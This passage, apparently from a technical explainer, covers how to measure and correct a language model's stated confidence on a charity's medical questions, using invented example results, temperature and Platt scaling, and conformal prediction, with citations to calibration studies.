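The charity collects 20 questions on each of 20 topics, such as drug interactions and skin conditions. If it split these 400 questions at random, using one half to fit a correction and the other to test it, questions about the same drug would appear in both halves. The correction could then pass the test because it reflects how well the model knows that drug. Holding out whole topics for the test, as Yax and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

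Results by topic are worth reporting too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models in each of six domains, with 250 questions per domain. The study's program for reading replies filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, and 980 of the 985 cases came from a single model that never stated 50 itself. The charity should count unreadable replies separately, because filled-in values would appear on the plot as real confidence.

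### Reading the two plots side by side

Clinicians grade the 400 answers. These are the invented results, next to those from an earlier test on 2,000 trivia questions:

| Stated confidence | Trivia answers | Fraction correct | Medical answers | Fraction correct | 95% interval (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 0.51 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0.69 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.44 to 0.65 |
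| 0.80 | 400 | 0.81 | 80 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 0.90 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

The summary measures are:

| | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ECE | below 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| b(1 − b), from a constant confidence | 0.145 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.71 |

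The trivia points lie on the line y = x, and all five medical points lie below it. The model is overconfident on medicine by 11 percentage points on average, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well as it did on trivia. Its Brier score on medicine is only 5% lower than the score it would get by giving every answer the same confidence, mostly because its stated confidence is too high.

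The error rate among answers with confidence of 0.9 or above matters most for the charity's decision. That rate was 8% on trivia and 16% on medicine (32 of 200 answers, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 22%), so the charity shouldn't launch the site with this rule.

### How many graded answers are enough?

For n independent answers with a success rate of 70%, the 95% interval for the gap between mean confidence and accuracy extends about

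1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n)

either way. (It is slightly narrower if the confidence carries real information.)

| Graded answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

With 100 answers, the charity would have only just detected an 11-point gap. Reading the plot bin by bin takes many more answers, about 2,000 to estimate accuracy to within 4.5 points in each of five bins and about 4,000 for ten bins.

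Answers about the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, which widens these intervals. If each topic has m questions and the correlation between two answers in a topic is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 questions per topic and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the interval for 400 answers becomes about ±6 points instead of ±4.5. Using 40 topics with ten questions each would give a narrower interval from the same number of labels.

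A developer can also grade only the confidence levels it plans to use. If the charity decides to show only answers with a stated confidence of 0.95, it needs to grade about 400 of them to measure a 90% success rate to within 3 points.

### How much calibration varies between domains

The medical test covers only medicine, so a developer who expects questions on other new subjects can use *leave-one-domain-out testing* to estimate how much calibration varies between domains. The developer tunes the confidence on every available domain except one, measures calibration on that one, and repeats this until each domain has been left out once.

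Suppose eight domains give gaps between confidence and accuracy of −4, 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 13 and 20 points. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 7.5. If gaps in domains of this sort follow a bell curve, the 95% range for a ninth domain is

7 ± 2.36 × 7.5 × √(1 + 1/8),

or from −12 to 26 points. (The 2.36 is the usual multiplier for a sample of eight.) So the developer can't even be confident about the direction of the error.

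Grading more questions in each domain would barely narrow the range, because most of the spread comes from differences between domains. With only eight domains, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 points. The calculation also assumes that the ninth domain resembles the other eight.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language models to judge whether answers written by a small model were correct. They fitted corrections for the judges' stated confidence in one domain and applied them in another. Their main experiment has 448 such transfers, but these reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they are not independent. The correlation between the difference in accuracy across two domains and the failure of a transfer was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. It fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.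 A difference in accuracy is therefore a weak warning sign, and measuring it takes labels that could be used to fit a correction instead.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The charity's confidence is on the wrong scale but still puts answers in a useful order, so recalibration is worth trying. *Temperature scaling* replaces each confidence p with

p′ = sigmoid(logit(p)/T),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and the sigmoid function reverses it, turning the result back into a probability. For a choice between two outcomes, this is the temperature formula described earlier. At T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, and the sigmoid of 1.18 is about 0.76. Whatever the temperature, a confidence of 0.5 never moves.

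*Platt scaling* has two adjustable numbers:

p′ = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b).

Changing b raises or lowers every confidence, including 0.5. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Some versions use p instead of its logit. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this older form fits overconfident scores poorly and can make already calibrated confidence worse. The logit form can leave calibrated confidence unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

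A program chooses T, or a and b, to minimize the average of −log p′ for right answers and −log(1 − p′) for wrong ones. On the charity's 400 answers, the best values are about T = 1.6 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.88 and b = −0.52 for Platt scaling:

| Stated confidence | Fraction correct | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
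| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Platt scaling fits better because the model is overconfident even at 0.5, a value that temperature scaling can't change. The charity still has to test the formula on new topics, since it chose a and b to match these answers.

It also has to reconsider its threshold, because no corrected confidence reaches 0.9 and the old rule would now send every question to the nurse. Afrin and Shihab measured a similar effect with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the resulting decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73, although the same kind of correction had improved the average Brier score.

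### What rescaling can't repair

As long as a is positive, both formulas keep the answers in the same order, so the charity's model has an AUROC of 0.71 before and after rescaling. In the 2022 experiment with trivia-trained confidence, rescaling could have corrected much of the error on arithmetic, but not the poor separation of right from wrong answers on the LAMBADA story passages.

Rescaling is guaranteed to keep answers in the same order of confidence only when the formula is applied to one number per answer. Applying a temperature to all the options of a multiple-choice question can change the order. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.62 on one question, with the rest spread evenly over three other options, and 0.60 on a second question, with the rest on one other option. At T = 2.5 these become 0.39 and 0.54, so the second question now has the higher confidence. Changing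 the temperature before sampling answers can also alter discrimination. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that tuning one such temperature improved both calibration and discrimination for confidence based on the meanings of sampled answers.

### Do corrections carry over?

In the most encouraging early result, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration with a temperature of 2.5. The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, so the error there was mostly in the scale of the model's confidence. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

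Later work supports this caution. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), models put nearly all their probability on one token, and the small remaining differences were mostly noise, so changing the temperature could do little to help. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows that Mistral-7B was still overconfident at high confidence levels on out-of-distribution questions after temperature scaling. The best temperature also varies. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on a set of two-option questions about latitude.

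A temperature fitted on one dataset can do harm when applied to another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for classifiers on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to a second collection. ECE didn't improve consistently, and confidence in wrong predictions went up. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushed confidence towards the extremes whether the prediction was right or wrong.

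Afrin and Shihab provide the most direct comparison for language models. These are averages over their 448 main transfers:

| Correction | Graded answers from the new domain | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted on one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
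| Temperature, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, fitted on the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction based on sixteen labels from the new domain did at least as well as any correction from other domains. The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. Most of the gain probably came from making extreme confidence less extreme. With eight domains, the differences between the temperature methods are too small to rank them.

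The case against borrowing a Platt formula is stronger. Each fit used only 24 graded answers to set two numbers, and in about a fifth of cases the slope a came out near zero, which gives every answer almost the same confidence. With four stronger judges, whose uncorrected confidence was better, a borrowed Platt formula made confidence worse in 55% of transfers, while one fitted on 16 new labels lowered the average Brier score by 0.118. Temperature scaling is probably the better starting point with 16 labels, and Platt scaling the better choice once there are a few hundred.

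### What is possible without new labels

Without graded answers to the new questions, every method needs an assumption about how those questions relate to the old ones. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary domains that have success rates of 1/4 and 3/4 but look identical until someone grades the answers. Any procedure that uses only the ungraded data must output the same confidence in both domains, so it is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

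**Agreement among samples** assumes that a model's consistency tracks its accuracy. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate confidence by sampling two answers to each question and checking whether they match. They show that the calibration error at confidence C is at most

(gap between C and consistency) + (gap between consistency and accuracy),

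where both gaps are averages over answers with that confidence. Ungraded answers are enough to shrink the first gap. They reveal nothing about the second.

The method substantially improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks, so the second gap must often have been modest. But it can also be large. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a GPQA science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the agreed answer was wrong 28% of the time.

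**Distance from the tuning data** can indicate that the old plot may not apply. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, trained confidence followed accuracy less closely on questions far from the training data. The charity could therefore measure how far its medical questions are from its trivia before paying for grading. This assumes that confidence is similarly reliable on questions the measure places close together, and a large distance doesn't show whether confidence will be too high or too low.

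Distance doesn't help the reweighting method described earlier, either. Afrin and Shihab trained a program to tell questions from two domains apart, and it usually did so perfectly. With no overlap between the domains to use, reweighting gave the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling.

Methods that estimate accuracy without labelled answers assume that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on new questions as on familiar ones. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy on that data. They then use the share of new answers above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy. On image and text classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

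This method can overestimate accuracy, as it does for the charity's model in medicine. On trivia, 75% of answers have a confidence of 0.8 or more, and adding half of those at 0.7 brings the share to about 82%, which matches the model's accuracy. In medicine, the same cut-off includes 70% of the answers plus half of another 20%, so the method estimates an accuracy of 80%, when the true figure is 70%. Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes that some methods even assume the classifier is already calibrated on the new data, which is what the charity wants to find out.

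Ranking domains by difficulty is a more modest goal, but it could help the charity choose which topics to grade first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted second models to predict a classifier's errors in 15 domains, then used the predictions to rank the domains. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the real ones.

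**Conformal prediction** produces a set of possible answers instead of a single confidence. The set is designed to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 graded multiple-choice questions. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new question, the set includes every option with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

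The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new question must be like another random draw from the same source as the 99. The 90% is an average over questions, so the rate for a single topic can be lower.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately violated the assumption by setting the threshold on one MMLU subject and testing it on another. They did this with 16 open models, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Giving more weight to graded questions that resembled the new subject made the sets contain the right answer more often, but also made them somewhat larger. This method needs a batch of ungraded questions from the new subject,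 and it assumes that questions with similar meanings get similar scores.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the model's weights, and found that tests with matched settings can substantially overstate how often the sets contain the right answer in actual use. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, with no labels from the new domain and no assumption linking it to the old one, a set guaranteed to be valid must in the worst case include nearly every option.

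### Patterns on the plot and what to do next

| Pattern | What it supports | What it doesn't support | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the line for familiar questions | Confidence matches accuracy on that source | Any claim about a new kind of question | Grade about 100 answers of the new kind |
| Points on the line for new questions, over a wide range of confidence | Confidence is right on average for this kind of question, model and prompt | Calibration within each topic | Plot the main topics separately |
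| A single cluster on the line | The average level is right | An ability to pick out wrong answers | Compute AUROC, and compare the Brier score with b(1 − b) |
| Rising points, all on one side of the line | A useful order on the wrong scale | Using the same correction in another subject | Fit Platt scaling on some topics and test it on others |
| Rising points that cross the line with a slope below 1 | Confidence is too extreme | Trusting a small gap between mean confidence and accuracy | Fit temperature scaling on some topics and test it on others |
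| A horizontal row of points | Confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | Hoping that rescaling will restore the separation | Try another signal, such as agreement or a second model |
| Accuracy that falls at the highest confidence | Repeated errors or a faulty answer key | Blaming the model before checking the key | Have an expert read the most confident "errors" |
| One stray point in a small bin | Very little | Any claim about that level of confidence | Grade more answers at that level |
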